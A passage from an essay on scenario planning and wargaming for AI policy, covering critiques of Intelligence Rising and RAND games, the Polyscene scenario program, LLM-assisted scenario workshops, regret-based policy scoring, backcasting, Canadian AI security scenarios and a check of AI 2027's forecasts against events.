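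RAND plans to look for trends across different scenarios. This will help less than it seems to if the scenarios are built alike. Attribution was a problem in both "Robot Insurgency" and "Societal Warfare", but the designers had given both crises an unclear culprit.

Some of the main findings from Intelligence Rising follow closely from its rules.

| What the facilitators report | What the designers or rules did |
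| --- | --- |
| Governments react too late | Companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early, and each team gets two policy actions per turn |
| China nationalises AI companies more easily, often to its advantage | American attempts had to pass extra checks, for example for opposition in Congress or lawsuits |
| China follows a steadier course than the United States | Every four years of game time, a dice roll decides an American election |
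| Racing to deploy tends to end badly | Every team that deploys rolls separately for safety |

The designers had good reason to include these rules, because American presidents do face Congress and the courts, and a game that ignored them would be worse. But the result is then the designers' own assumption, acted out by the players, so the 43 games add no evidence for it.

Players' refusal to delay deployment looks like stronger evidence, because the rules allowed them to wait and the facilitator reminded them that they could. But teams often reached transformative AI on the final turn, when they had no later turn in which to use the time gained by waiting. Players also don't have to live with the outcome, while real executives would have more to lose and more time. To separate these explanations, the facilitator could run some games without telling players which turn is the last.

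The results also depend on who plays, and the players weren't a random sample. All five of the Intelligence Rising games played at conferences took place within the effective altruism community, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Of the 50 people who played "Robot Insurgency", 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former officials. One run had 11 analysts and a single official. A finding that "participants in all exercises" wanted something may therefore largely reflect the views of analysts rather than officials.

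Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They note that the three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, wrote the paper and regularly compared notes, so their impressions aren't independent. The facilitators filled in documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. As a safeguard, a co-author who hadn't facilitated led the review, and each facilitator listed their observations separately before they discussed them. But the paper mostly uses phrases such as "in most games" instead of counts, so readers can't check how often a pattern occurred.

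The designers also made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to consider that change might come sooner than expected, and a short timeline kept the politics familiar. Avin and colleagues had called this a limitation in their earlier paper and said they pointed it out in every debrief. By 2025, the designers found that real progress had been closer to the game than to their estimates. This is a fair reply to the charge of exaggeration, but one good guess about speed doesn't show that the game's assumptions about China or Congress were right.

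Leaving most of the world out of the game is harder to defend. The designers reply that in early free-form games, teams that neither built advanced AI nor regulated its builders had few options and hardly affected the outcome, though those games depended even more on the facilitator's rulings. If the designers are right, the ministry would also have few options and little influence, since it would be one of those teams.

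Games are more convincing when they reveal a possibility that nobody had considered. In one run of "Robot Insurgency", players pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications network, so any plan that relied on calling companies and allies might fail. Only one group raised this, but it doesn't matter how often players think of it, because the ministry can check its own plan for the problem. Its hospital plan begins with a telephone call, and it can find out this week whether it has another way to reach the hospitals.

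Girven describes the aim of the RAND games as "not prediction but preparedness", which fits this use well. He also makes the more ambitious claim that each run adds to an empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI. Supporting that claim requires a different design.

### Running the same game with a different script

Smith and colleagues propose the most useful next step, which is to run "Robot Insurgency" again with players able to identify the attacker quickly, or with the same attack on better-protected infrastructure. If players still couldn't agree on a response after identifying the attacker, slow attribution wasn't the main obstacle. If they agreed within minutes, the case for investing in attribution would be much stronger. RAND made small changes between the four original runs, but to sharpen the discussion rather than to compare versions.

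In 2023, the makers of Intelligence Rising added a "policy tree" that drew on research into how governments could regulate advanced AI. Their paper leaves out the games that used it, which kept the 43 games it covers similar. Comparing the two groups might have shown whether government teams act late because they lack ideas. If teams with a menu of policies still reacted one turn late, players' inexperience would be a less likely explanation.

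For a fair comparison, the organiser should assign groups to versions at random and keep the facilitators the same, or rotate them between versions. Each group counts as one observation, because 12 people who talk for two hours influence one another. The number of observations is therefore small. Suppose the ministry runs two versions of its hospital game with four groups each. In version A, no law compels developers to grant access, and in version B there is one. All four groups in version A ask for more testers, and only one group in version B does. If the script made no difference and the same five groups would have asked anyway, the chance of all four version A groups being among them is

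5 / 70 ≈ 7%.

There are 70 ways to choose four groups out of eight, and five ways to choose four from the five that ask. Even such a lopsided result would be only suggestive. With 12 players in each group, the eight games would take 192 hours of guests' time, compared with 112 hours for the seven-hour workshop with 16 people.

A less expensive check takes about ten minutes. Before the game, the designer lists what players will probably ask for and gives the list to a colleague. If the players make exactly those requests, the report should present them as an assumption the players accepted. Unexpected requests deserve more space, and a second run with a new script can focus on them.

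Other teams could also build their own games about AI, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest. Their players were mostly young, educated people in Europe and North America, and their game has roles only for the United States, China and their companies. A team in Brazil or Indonesia would probably start with different roles and a different crisis. If its players also refused to delay deployment, under rules the Cambridge group hadn't written, that would be better evidence than another 43 games under the existing rules.

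## Using software and language models to write scenarios

Workshop stories and game scripts take a few people weeks to write, so software that wrote them would let a small ministry do much more. Abdelwahed and colleagues name three problems that automation might fix. First, a workshop considers few factors and usually produces three to five stories. Second, its experts bring their own biases, and the evidence that scenario planning corrects these is mixed. Third, few organisations have the resources to repeat the exercise whenever circumstances change.

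Software for building scenarios existed long before chatbots. In cross-impact balance analysis, experts judge how strongly each outcome of one driver helps or hinders each outcome of the others, and a program keeps the combinations in which those influences are consistent with one another. Like morphological analysis, this method describes an end state but not how the world got there. IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor, from 2018, produced chains of events. Analysts supplied causes and their likelihoods, and the program searched for the most likely chains that could explain the warning signs the analysts had observed, then grouped similar chains into scenarios. A program that selects likely chains will tend to favour familiar futures, although scenario planning is supposed to help people look beyond them.

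### How Polyscene builds a set

Abdelwahed and colleagues published their own program, Polyscene, in October 2026. It doesn't rank futures at all. They explain it with a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972, and the work goes in four steps:

1. The analyst lists who can act, what can happen, and what must be true before it can happen. The Shell version has five possible events: war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, the oil cartel imposes an embargo, the cartel splits, and the importer's economy grows. One limit is that an embargo can't stay in force once the cartel has split.
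2. The analyst turns this into a question by stating what each actor wants, what the organisation cares about (here, the importer's ability to buy oil) and which drivers separate one future from another (whether the cartel holds together and whether there is war).
3. The starting situation goes in. For real cases, a script reads it from news and economic data. The organisation's expected future goes in too, which for Shell was a united cartel and peace.
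4. The analyst sets a maximum number of events. The program searches every permitted sequence up to that length and returns one story for each distinct outcome on the drivers.

The program enforces the usual tests for scenarios as rules during its search. Each actor's move must serve that actor's aims, prepare for a later move that does, or respond to another actor's move. Events must connect, so a scenario can't include a war that nobody reacts to. By the end, something the organisation cares about must have changed, and the drivers must differ from what the organisation expected.

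With at most three events, the Shell version allows 14 sequences, including the one in which nothing happens. Ten fail because they include a war or a cartel split that has no further consequences. Two more fail because they leave the importer's ability to buy oil unchanged. In one of the remaining two, a war is followed by resupply and then an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and growth follows.

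Because of the last rule, Polyscene never returns the surprise-free future, which Wack always included so that managers would accept the set of scenarios. Analysts can switch off any rule, and they probably should switch off this one for a workshop.

### The conflict case

The larger demonstration covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can end up at war or not, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations. The analysts wrote 65 types of event, based on a standard classification of news about relations between states, and allowed at most five events per story. The program took about eight seconds on a laptop to find the eight combinations it could reach, five of which contain a single war.

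| War | The program's story | By 1 January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iran and Israel | Israel masses forces and strikes | They exchanged strikes in 2024 and June 2025 |
| Iran and the United States | Iran masses forces and strikes | The United States struck first, in June 2025 |
| Russia and Ukraine | Russia makes demands, Ukraine asks Iran for support and threatens Russia, Russia masses forces and attacks | Russia invaded in February 2022 |
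| Iran and Ukraine | Iran masses forces and strikes, then masses forces against the United States | No war |
| Russia and the United States | Russia imposes sanctions, the United States asks Iran for support, Russia threatens, the United States masses forces and strikes | No war |

The other three outcomes combine two wars each. None of the ten pairs that the program left at peace fought.

The outcomes look better than the stories. Iran starts out hostile to Ukraine and the United States, yet both ask it for help against Russia, because no rule forbids asking an enemy. Each of the eight stories also shows only one route to its outcome, the first that Polyscene's search happens to find.

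The limit on events also keeps the set from including the war in Ukraine together with an American war with Iran, though the two overlapped in June 2025. Raising the limit to seven events adds that combination and gives 11 outcomes. The ministry's hospital story has five steps, so a limit of four would have excluded it.

### The shipping case

The second demonstration examines how trouble on a shipping route could affect a manufacturer's stock of parts or a refiner's stock of crude oil. It has 17 types of event and three drivers: whether the route is closed, whether ships have diverted, and whether the manufacturer has stopped a production line. The program returned the same three outcomes for all four routes: the route is closed, ships have diverted, or both.

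| Route | What happened | What the program's set contained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suez Canal, March 2021 | The ship Ever Given blocked the canal for six days, and some ships went round Africa | Closed and diverted |
| Suez Canal, from December 2023 | Lines avoided the Red Sea after attacks on ships | Diverted, but because of a blockage |
| Suez Canal, January 2024 | Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants | Nothing |
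| Panama Canal, from mid-2023 | Drought cut traffic, and Maersk moved some cargo by rail | Diverted, but because of a blockage, and by sea |
| Baltimore, from March 2024 | A ship hit the Key Bridge, and lines used other ports | Closed and diverted |
| Strait of Hormuz | None of the three outcomes by January 2026 | All three outcomes |

Abdelwahed and colleagues don't count the Ever Given as a success, because they had used it to set the thresholds for calling a route closed.

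The missing factory stoppages are the most instructive failure. In the model, a stoppage can occur only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which makes it the seventh event. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that raising the limit on events could produce a stoppage, but their results show the same three Suez outcomes at seven events. The problem seems to be that the model treats a late delivery as one event whether it lasts a day or a month. Rail is missing from the Panama story because nobody had put a railway in the model.

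So the participants' biases end up in the list of events and rules, where a colleague can at least read them and object. The ministry would have to write most of its list by hand, as the shipping team did, and decide, for example, whether a developer can refuse access to a government that is also a large customer. Officials might learn more from arguing over that rule than from the resulting stories.

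### How far a look back counts as a test

The starting data already listed seven of the 15 pairs as hostile or tense, including all three that went to war. Polyscene's contribution was to drop two of the seven, Russia with Israel and China with the United States, neither of which fought. Five pairs picked at random from the 15 would have had about a 2% chance (66 / 3,003) of including all three wars, but random choice is a poor comparison because these tensions were already known in January 2021.

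The analysts also wrote the model in 2026, knowing what had happened. Five of the six countries in it are the ones that fought these three wars. India and Pakistan exchanged strikes in May 2025, which would count as a war by the definition used to check the results, but the model includes neither country. That definition is looser than the one used for the starting situation, which required at least 280 uses of force by each side in a week of news reports.

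The team tried to limit hindsight by setting its thresholds for the conflict case on news from 2020, using economic figures from 2019, and taking the shipping events from research published before 2021. It presents the look back as an illustration and doesn't claim that it is a test in its own right, which seems correct. Hindsight can easily produce a success without anyone intending it, but a miss like the factory stoppages is harder to explain away, so the misses deserve more trust.

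A proper test would freeze the model and publish its scenarios before the events occur. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports on a tournament of this kind, though it concerned business ventures and involved no scenario writing. The ministry could run a similar test cheaply by dating its rules, sealing them for two years, and then looking for events that no rule allowed.

### Language models as drafters

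A language model needs no list of rules and writes readable prose, but its stories are not guaranteed to be consistent. In *AI‐assisted scenario generation for strategic planning*, an early study of scenarios written by ChatGPT, Spaniol and Rowland (2023) warned practitioners to check its drafts and not to pass them off as their own. Two years later, 63% of foresight experts in the World Economic Forum survey were using AI to develop scenarios, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*. The experts valued it mainly for saving time, and many distrusted the quality of what it wrote. In the private sector 93% said they had the skills to use it, against 53% in the public sector, where the ministry would be recruiting.

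People can do the analysis and have software write it up. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) tried this in an experiment called *instant scenarios*, and the organisers called the result "fast-food foresight" so that nobody would expect too much.

The two companies in the Oxford article, Unum and Fazer, did much the same. Unum's staff had a model turn outlines into narratives and three-minute videos only after groups had worked out the chains of events with cards. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that using the model cut the time needed to produce such material by 40% at Unum and 50% at Fazer, though they give no measurements. To check the model's output, Unum's staff read the original documents behind its claims, and Fazer asked outside experts to review its descriptions.

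Fazer also asked the model to make its descriptions more captivating. A ministry should be wary of doing this, since readers already find detailed stories too convincing. Fazer's request for a second opinion on each scenario, including reasons why it might not be plausible, is safer to copy.

### The recycling workshop in Borås

Persson, Amann and colleagues, in *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, used a language model for more of the process. They ran a full-day workshop for ten managers of a municipal energy and waste company in the Swedish city of Borås. Two groups each chose one direction for each of seven trends, such as product design and energy prices. A facilitator typed the choices into ChatGPT, and the managers listened to a talk while it wrote the scenarios.

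The group behind the scenario "Tough match" had chosen more reuse and as much recycling as possible. In the model's draft, recycling had become harder and less efficient. The draft also included an unrequested race to extract the last valuable raw materials from nature. In one of the two scenarios, the model also described a trend as good when some managers considered it bad. Persson and colleagues count that disagreement as a benefit because it got people talking, and they may be right. The disagreement also shows that the causal links came from the model rather than the group.

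Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 3.8 for the statement that creating a scenario had made them feel ownership of it and 4.3 for the statement that ChatGPT had added value. One remembered "almost nothing" of the scenarios. There was no comparison group that wrote its stories by hand, so we can't tell whether using ChatGPT strengthened or weakened the feeling of ownership.

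Persson and colleagues also checked whether respondents were biased towards their own scenarios, but six answers are too few to tell. Half of the respondents thought their own scenario the most accurate, and the paper concludes from this that there was little bias. With four scenarios to choose from, however, one or two of the six would have picked their own if they had chosen at random, and three or more would have done so about 17% of the time.

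### When everyone has a chatbot

For *Crystal Ball or Glass Marble*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Schaaf (2023) ran three scenario workshops with 14 people at the consultancy KPMG. In the last one, participants used ChatGPT themselves, and during the writing stage they stopped talking to each other and typed. After a long silence, the facilitator told them to discuss the scenarios, and nearly all of them closed their laptops.

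Seven people answered questions about the tool, six of them from that workshop. Most found it useful, especially for getting unstuck and for questioning their own reasoning, but they doubted that it had improved the results. One wrote that it had "replaced my creativity". Participants also treated its ideas differently from their colleagues' ideas. When somebody gave a well-phrased answer, others asked whether it came from ChatGPT and whether they could trust it, but nobody asked a colleague for sources.

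Both workshops used ChatGPT 3.5, which is far behind current models, so the complaints about generic answers are out of date. But a better chatbot would probably make the silence longer.

### Comparing machines with people

A fair comparison would give people and a model the same brief and have readers judge the scenarios without knowing who wrote which. The closest experiments don't do this. *AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) reports that two of its authors judged 30 of 34 machine-written scenarios valid, but it did not compare them with human-written ones. One measure was how closely a scenario followed the documents given to the model, which could penalise scenarios that challenge those documents.

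*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) found that fiction written by AI alone was less diverse than fiction written by people alone, even when the researchers increased the randomness of the model's output. If the same holds for scenarios, a model asked for four futures will tend to write four versions of the same future. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* suggests that this is a concern because a model's errors are systematic, while human errors differ from person to person. It is safest for people to choose the drivers that distinguish the scenarios and use the model only to write the prose.

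### Whether the learning lies in the writing

The main objection to using these tools is that people learn from a scenario by working it out themselves. Cristofaro et al. (2026) model managers' foresight as leading to innovative behaviour through cognitive engagement, which is roughly how hard they think. On that view, a draft that saves people the thinking also removes the benefit. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) also notes that people often feel less ownership of ideas they produced with a language model, and may then lack the will to carry them out. Barnett and colleagues classed five computing studies as owned by their participants, and in all five, non-experts alone had created the scenarios.

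Defenders of drafting scenarios with language models reply that participants rarely write the stories anyway. Staff usually write them after the workshop, and Shell's executives did not write Wack's scenarios. The defenders argue that participants lose nothing when a model replaces the staff writer, and that if a draft is ready on the day, participants can argue about it before they leave.

The reply is sound only if people still do the reasoning and spend the time they save on argument. Unum's groups built the chain of events themselves, but the savings were in staff time after the workshop, so participants gained no time for argument. The managers in Borås picked directions from a list and the model supplied the causes. The time it spent writing was used for a talk.

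Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri (2025), in *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI*, found that managers used ChatGPT to do the whole job, to confirm what they already believed, or to look up information that supported their own thinking. Using it to confirm beliefs may be the most dangerous of these for the ministry. If an official asks for a story in which developers keep cooperating, ChatGPT will write a fluent one, and the department's implicit scenario will look like research.

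For the ministry's workshop, each group could write its story as a row of cards, one event per card, with who acts and why. A facilitator could have a model turn the cards into a page over lunch, telling it not to add causes. The group would then cross out anything it hadn't decided and ask the model for the best reasons why the story couldn't happen. If the cards take one hour instead of the two scheduled for writing, the groups would have 150 minutes to test the plan instead of 90. Having one laptop per group, operated by the facilitator, should avoid the silence at KPMG.

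The ministry also has to choose whose model to use. Its scenarios cover the possibility that the leading developers shut it out, and those developers own most of the best models. Sending them the draft plan would reveal where the ministry expects the laboratory to fail. An open-weight model running on the ministry's own computers would be good enough to turn the cards into prose.

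## Turning scenarios into policy choices and warning signs

Once the ministry's groups have crossed out everything the language model made up, they have four stories and a list of ways the laboratory could fail. The senior official still has to decide whether to fund it, and no single story can settle that, since at most one of the four will resemble what happens. Getting from the stories to a decision takes five steps:

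1. Write down at least three options, including carrying on as now. Each should state who does what, from when and at what cost. An option like "strengthen oversight" is too vague to fail in any future.
2. Take each option through every scenario. Write one sentence on what happens to it there, and only then give it a score.
3. Where an option does badly, ask whether a small change would rescue it, and enter the changed version as a new option.
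4. Compare the scores to find a robust option.
5. For the futures in which the chosen option still does badly, name signposts, meaning observable events that would show the world moving that way, and give one person the job of watching for them.

### Scoring three policies in two futures

Suppose a labour ministry has to decide how to help people who lose their jobs to AI. It is planning for a slow scenario, in which AI displaces workers gradually, and a fast one, in which jobs disappear sooner than new ones appear. It can pay only for retraining, offer services such as health care to everyone regardless of employment, or pass a law now that expands support automatically once job losses reach a set level. The scores below, from 0 to 10, are invented.

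| Option | Score if slow | Score if fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining only | 8 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Universal services | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Law with a trigger | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An option's regret is the gap between its score and the best score any option gets in the same future. Retraining scores best in the slow future and universal services score best in the fast one. The trigger law is never the best option, but it is the robust one because it is never more than one point behind.

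Officials can also compare averages. If p is the chance of the fast future, retraining scores 8 − 6p on average, universal services 4 + 3p, and the trigger law 7 − p. The law beats retraining when

7 − p > 8 − 6p, so p > 20%,

and it beats universal services when

7 − p > 4 + 3p, so p < 75%.

An official who thinks the fast future is 30% likely and a colleague who thinks it is 70% likely should therefore choose the same law. This makes the dispute about putting probabilities on scenarios somewhat less important, because a rough range is enough here.

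The result is more sensitive to the law's score in the fast future. If the support arrives late and the law scores 3 instead of 6, it beats retraining only when p is above 50% and universal services only when p is below 43%, so it is never the best choice on average. It needs a score above 3.25 to be the best choice for some value of p. The officials should therefore spend their time on whether the law would work quickly enough rather than on whether p is 40% or 50%.

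A known flaw of regret is that adding an option can change how the existing policies compare. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, a large universal payment that starts at once and scores 0 in the slow future and 10 in the fast one. Its largest regret is 8, so nobody would choose it on regret. But it raises the best score in the fast future, so the trigger law's largest regret rises from 1 to 4, level with universal services, although neither policy has changed. A policy's average score doesn't depend on the other options, so it is worth working out both averages and regret.

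A small regret doesn't make an option good, either. If the best score in the fast future were 3, an option that scored 2 would have a regret of only 1 but would still leave many people in poverty. For taxes and public debt, officials can replace invented scores with calculations. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) assess how different combinations of faster growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income going to owners of capital would affect American federal debt.

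### What the Washington workshop supported

All three options came up in some form at the workshop that Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust held in Washington in July 2026. Before the meeting, the organisers said in Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* that they were looking for "no-regrets" actions, worth taking whichever future arrives. Before the vote, some groups discussed the United States and others the rest of the world.

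In the American discussions, support centered on taxing the wealth that AI creates, extending collective bargaining, making unemployment insurance more generous, and training people through community colleges and apprenticeships. Participants also wanted services that don't depend on having a job. They proposed providing these by expanding Medicare and Social Security, the existing federal health insurance and pension schemes, in case the fast scenario left no time to set up new ones. This is an example of the procedure's third step, because the fast scenario changed how they would deliver the policy.

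Participants in the global discussions favoured open-source AI models trained on local data, conditions on AI in public purchasing, a say for workers in how employers use AI, and better international data on AI's effects on jobs. They were wary of funding these measures with loans because many countries already have heavy debts.

The most useful disagreement was over training. The American participants favoured it in both futures, while the global participants favoured it mainly in the slow one and preferred public investment and social protection in the fast one. In the invented table, the global participants would accept a low score for retraining in the fast future, while the Americans would give it more than 2. If it scored 5, retraining would beat the trigger law on average whenever the fast future was less than 50% likely. So the disagreement would change the decision, and evidence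 on how displaced workers fare after retraining could help settle it.

Many participants told Partnership on AI they worried that the proposals were too small for the fast future, and a single vote for the most promising ideas can't show whether they were. To find no-regrets actions, the organisers would need to have each participant score every proposal twice, once for each future, and then look at the lowest scores as well as the regrets. If every proposal scored 3 or less in the fast future, the group would need new proposals rather than a ranking of the old ones.

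The organisers call the results a snapshot of where support was building, and plan to test the proposals further. The Windfall Trust is due to publish a fuller version of the scenarios in autumn 2026, and Partnership on AI's recommendations should follow by the end of the year.

### Making a trigger work in time

Some groups in Washington proposed triggers that would expand unemployment insurance automatically. Others replied that governments have only built such policies after a crisis forced them to. If they are right, parliament won't pass the labour ministry's law before a shock, and the law's scores of 7 and 6 don't apply. Officials could still draft the law and build its payment system now, so that parliament could pass it within weeks of a shock. This version would probably score a little lower in the fast future, and it should have its own row in the table.

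Planners who tie policies to triggers need to choose those triggers carefully. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes a three-tier proposal from the AI company Anthropic. Capital accounts and wage insurance would begin now. Expanded unemployment insurance would follow if unemployment reached recession levels. Something like a universal basic income, funded by new taxes, would follow only if unemployment rose above any level on record.

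Both later tiers depend on unemployment, which may be the wrong thing to measure. In Partnership on AI's slow scenario, people lose hours, move to contract work and earn less predictably, but the headline unemployment rate gives politicians no reason to act. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes another workshop, where more than 40 people discussed a 2030 scenario in which economic growth had nearly doubled and underemployment had risen from 8% to 14%. A trigger tied only to unemployment might never fire in either future.

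In the fast future, the same trigger could fire too late. Suppose unemployment starts at 4% and rises by half a percentage point a month, and the law takes effect when the three-month average reaches 7%, which happens in month 7. The statistics office publishes the figure a month later, and the benefits agency needs four more months to make the first payments, so the money arrives in month 12, when unemployment is 10%. A lower threshold would help, but it would also trigger payments in ordinary recessions. Preparing the agency in advance seems better, since cutting its four months to one would bring the payments forward to month 9 without adding false alarms.

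### Working backwards from a good future

Scoring only compares existing options, but backcasting from a desired future can produce new ones. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) describes a workshop that combined backcasting with historical cases. RAND and the Long Run Institute held the workshop in Washington in June 2024. Its 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, one from each party.

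During the seven-hour day, each of two groups received a scenario for 2045 in which AI had helped people to flourish. In "Rising Choir", billions of people take part in decisions through an open-source AI tool that gathers and summarises their opinions, and robots do most daily tasks. In "The Singularis", people enhanced with AI live alongside people who have chosen not to be. The participants had to imagine that they had written a best-selling book in 2045 explaining how things had turned out so well. They considered what had happened between 2025 and 2030, and which surprises had helped or got in the way. After an hour, a professional journalist interviewed a member of each group as if the book had just come out.

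Over lunch, historians from the institute presented three cases: machines that displaced workers, the booms and crashes that came with electricity and other new technologies, and the monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The groups then revised their paths.

The Rising Choir group spent much of the morning disputing its scenario, whose assumptions included a twentyfold increase in the size of the world economy by 2045. That would take growth of about 16% a year for 20 years, compared with the usual 3% or so, so their scepticism is understandable. The Singularis group did sketch a path, in which patients with chronic illnesses ask for AI implants, regulators approve them as treatments, and the treatments gradually become enhancements. After lunch, both groups turned to institutions. One discussed which 20th-century bodies would need rebuilding. The other concluded that government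 has too little technical expertise to regulate AI flexibly, and few advisers outside the large technology companies.

Lempert and colleagues believe that the historical cases widened the discussion. They may have, but the groups were also on their second attempt and had finished arguing about the premises. The organisers did no formal evaluation, but they suggest that future workshops give the cases to only some groups, which would separate the two explanations.

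Lempert and colleagues mainly advise beginning with scenarios that the participants write themselves, even if this extends the workshop from one day to two. Participants in an earlier RAND backcasting study were already committed to ending traffic deaths, so they could start planning how to do it immediately. The Washington participants had no shared idea of a good future with AI, so the organisers had to give them one. Lempert and colleagues also recommend a wider mix of participants and more detailed scenarios backed by data. In a one-day workshop, participants could spend the first half hour editing a short draft scenario to remove whatever they find absurd.

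The testing laboratory would be easier to work back from, because officials can agree on a modest goal. Suppose that by July 2030 its 40 staff examine every leading model before it goes on sale in the country. Training takes three years, so the staff must start by July 2027. They will also need a legal right of access to the models when they finish training. If a bill takes 18 months to pass and a year to come into force, parliament must receive it by January 2028. Before that, someone has to consult the developers and write the bill. Working back from the goal shows that the hiring and the legal work have to run at the same time, which a table of scores wouldn't have shown.

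### Preparing for more than one AI future

In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day exercise in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and staff from AI companies. The background paper combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control over AI and three possible numbers of leading developers, giving 30 futures. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain how the organisers chose five of these and what governments might do in each.

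| Scenario for 2030 | Suggested response |
| --- | --- |
| AI Stall: about the same AI as today, but easier to control | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice: advanced AI, short of human level, on which society depends heavily | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition: two or more superintelligent systems under human control | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of war |
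| Hyperpower: one superintelligent system under human control | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI: at least one superintelligent system that nobody controls | Cooperate internationally so that nobody builds one |

The table pairs each future with one response, so a government that knows which future is coming can use it to decide what to do. To choose under uncertainty, officials would also have to try each response in the other four futures. Promoting adoption suits a stall, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota point out that widespread adoption also increases the risks of misuse and systemic failure, which are the problem in Precarious Precipice. Testing the 20 combinations the table leaves out would take three hours and 20 minutes at ten minutes each.

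Cooperation appears in three of the five rows, so preparing for it is probably the option that comes closest to being robust. Countries that don't build the most advanced AI can prepare for it too. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that if the leading powers won't cooperate yet, other governments can lay the groundwork for agreements that those powers could join later.

They conclude that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including human-level or superintelligent AI within five years. They argue that even a 5% chance would make having no plan irresponsible. The organisers chose extreme scenarios because governments neglect them, so the workshop can't show how likely those scenarios are. The argument from the stakes still holds, but it doesn't establish how much to spend. Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight centre, ran two of the discussion groups in Ottawa.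 In February 2026 it published four scenarios of its own in *Foresight on AI* to help officials question their assumptions.

Finance ministries have received similar advice. According to News Ghana, Bo Li, a deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in Washington in April 2026 that governments should not lock their policies into one view of how capable AI will be or how fast it will spread. The IMF had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others on two scenarios, one with gradual, uneven adoption and one with a faster, wider rollout. Li said that the right labour, monetary and fiscal policies could differ sharply between them. He recommended policies with high option value, meaning that they keep later choices open. The trigger law is an example. It scores one point lower than retraining in the slow future, but 6 instead of 2 in the fast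 one.

### Checking *AI 2027* against events

A government that has kept its options open needs signposts to know when to use them. Most scenarios don't specify what should happen by when, so nobody can check them. An exception is *AI 2027* (2025), in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy and gave many dates and numbers. They later graded its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

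| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The coding score rose 2.5 points from its starting level of 72%, compared with 13 points in the scenario. The authors thought that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. They calculated that the quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. At that pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which *AI 2027* places within 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to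 between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method and the baseline. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first to keep that subject from dominating. Across all 15 individually, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 66% of the pace in their published graph, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a typical run of their model, the pace was 104%. The authors also graded their own predictions, though they published the list of predictions and results. An organiser can avoid some of these disputes by writing down the measures, expected values and averaging method on the day the scenarios are finished.

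Judging by the February grading, events were running well behind the scenario. Nine months later, the same group thought the most important measure was ahead of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that the scores of Anthropic's models on standard tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

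In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level they put five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given this a chance of under 4%. In February, Lifland expected AI to automate coding fully in the early 2030s. By November, he and his colleagues all thought that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They wrote the update in a hurry and warn that it may contain errors.

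The forecasts thus moved by several years in nine months, and the biggest single reason was one report. Outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responds that the redactions do make METR's work harder to check, but that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

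The ministry has the same difficulty with its own critical uncertainty. The best evidence of how fast AI is improving is inside the companies, and officials would lose it if the companies shut out foreign testers. The ministry therefore needs some signposts it can see from outside. One could be a year in which no leading developer lets an independent evaluator publish anything.

### Choosing signposts and someone to watch them

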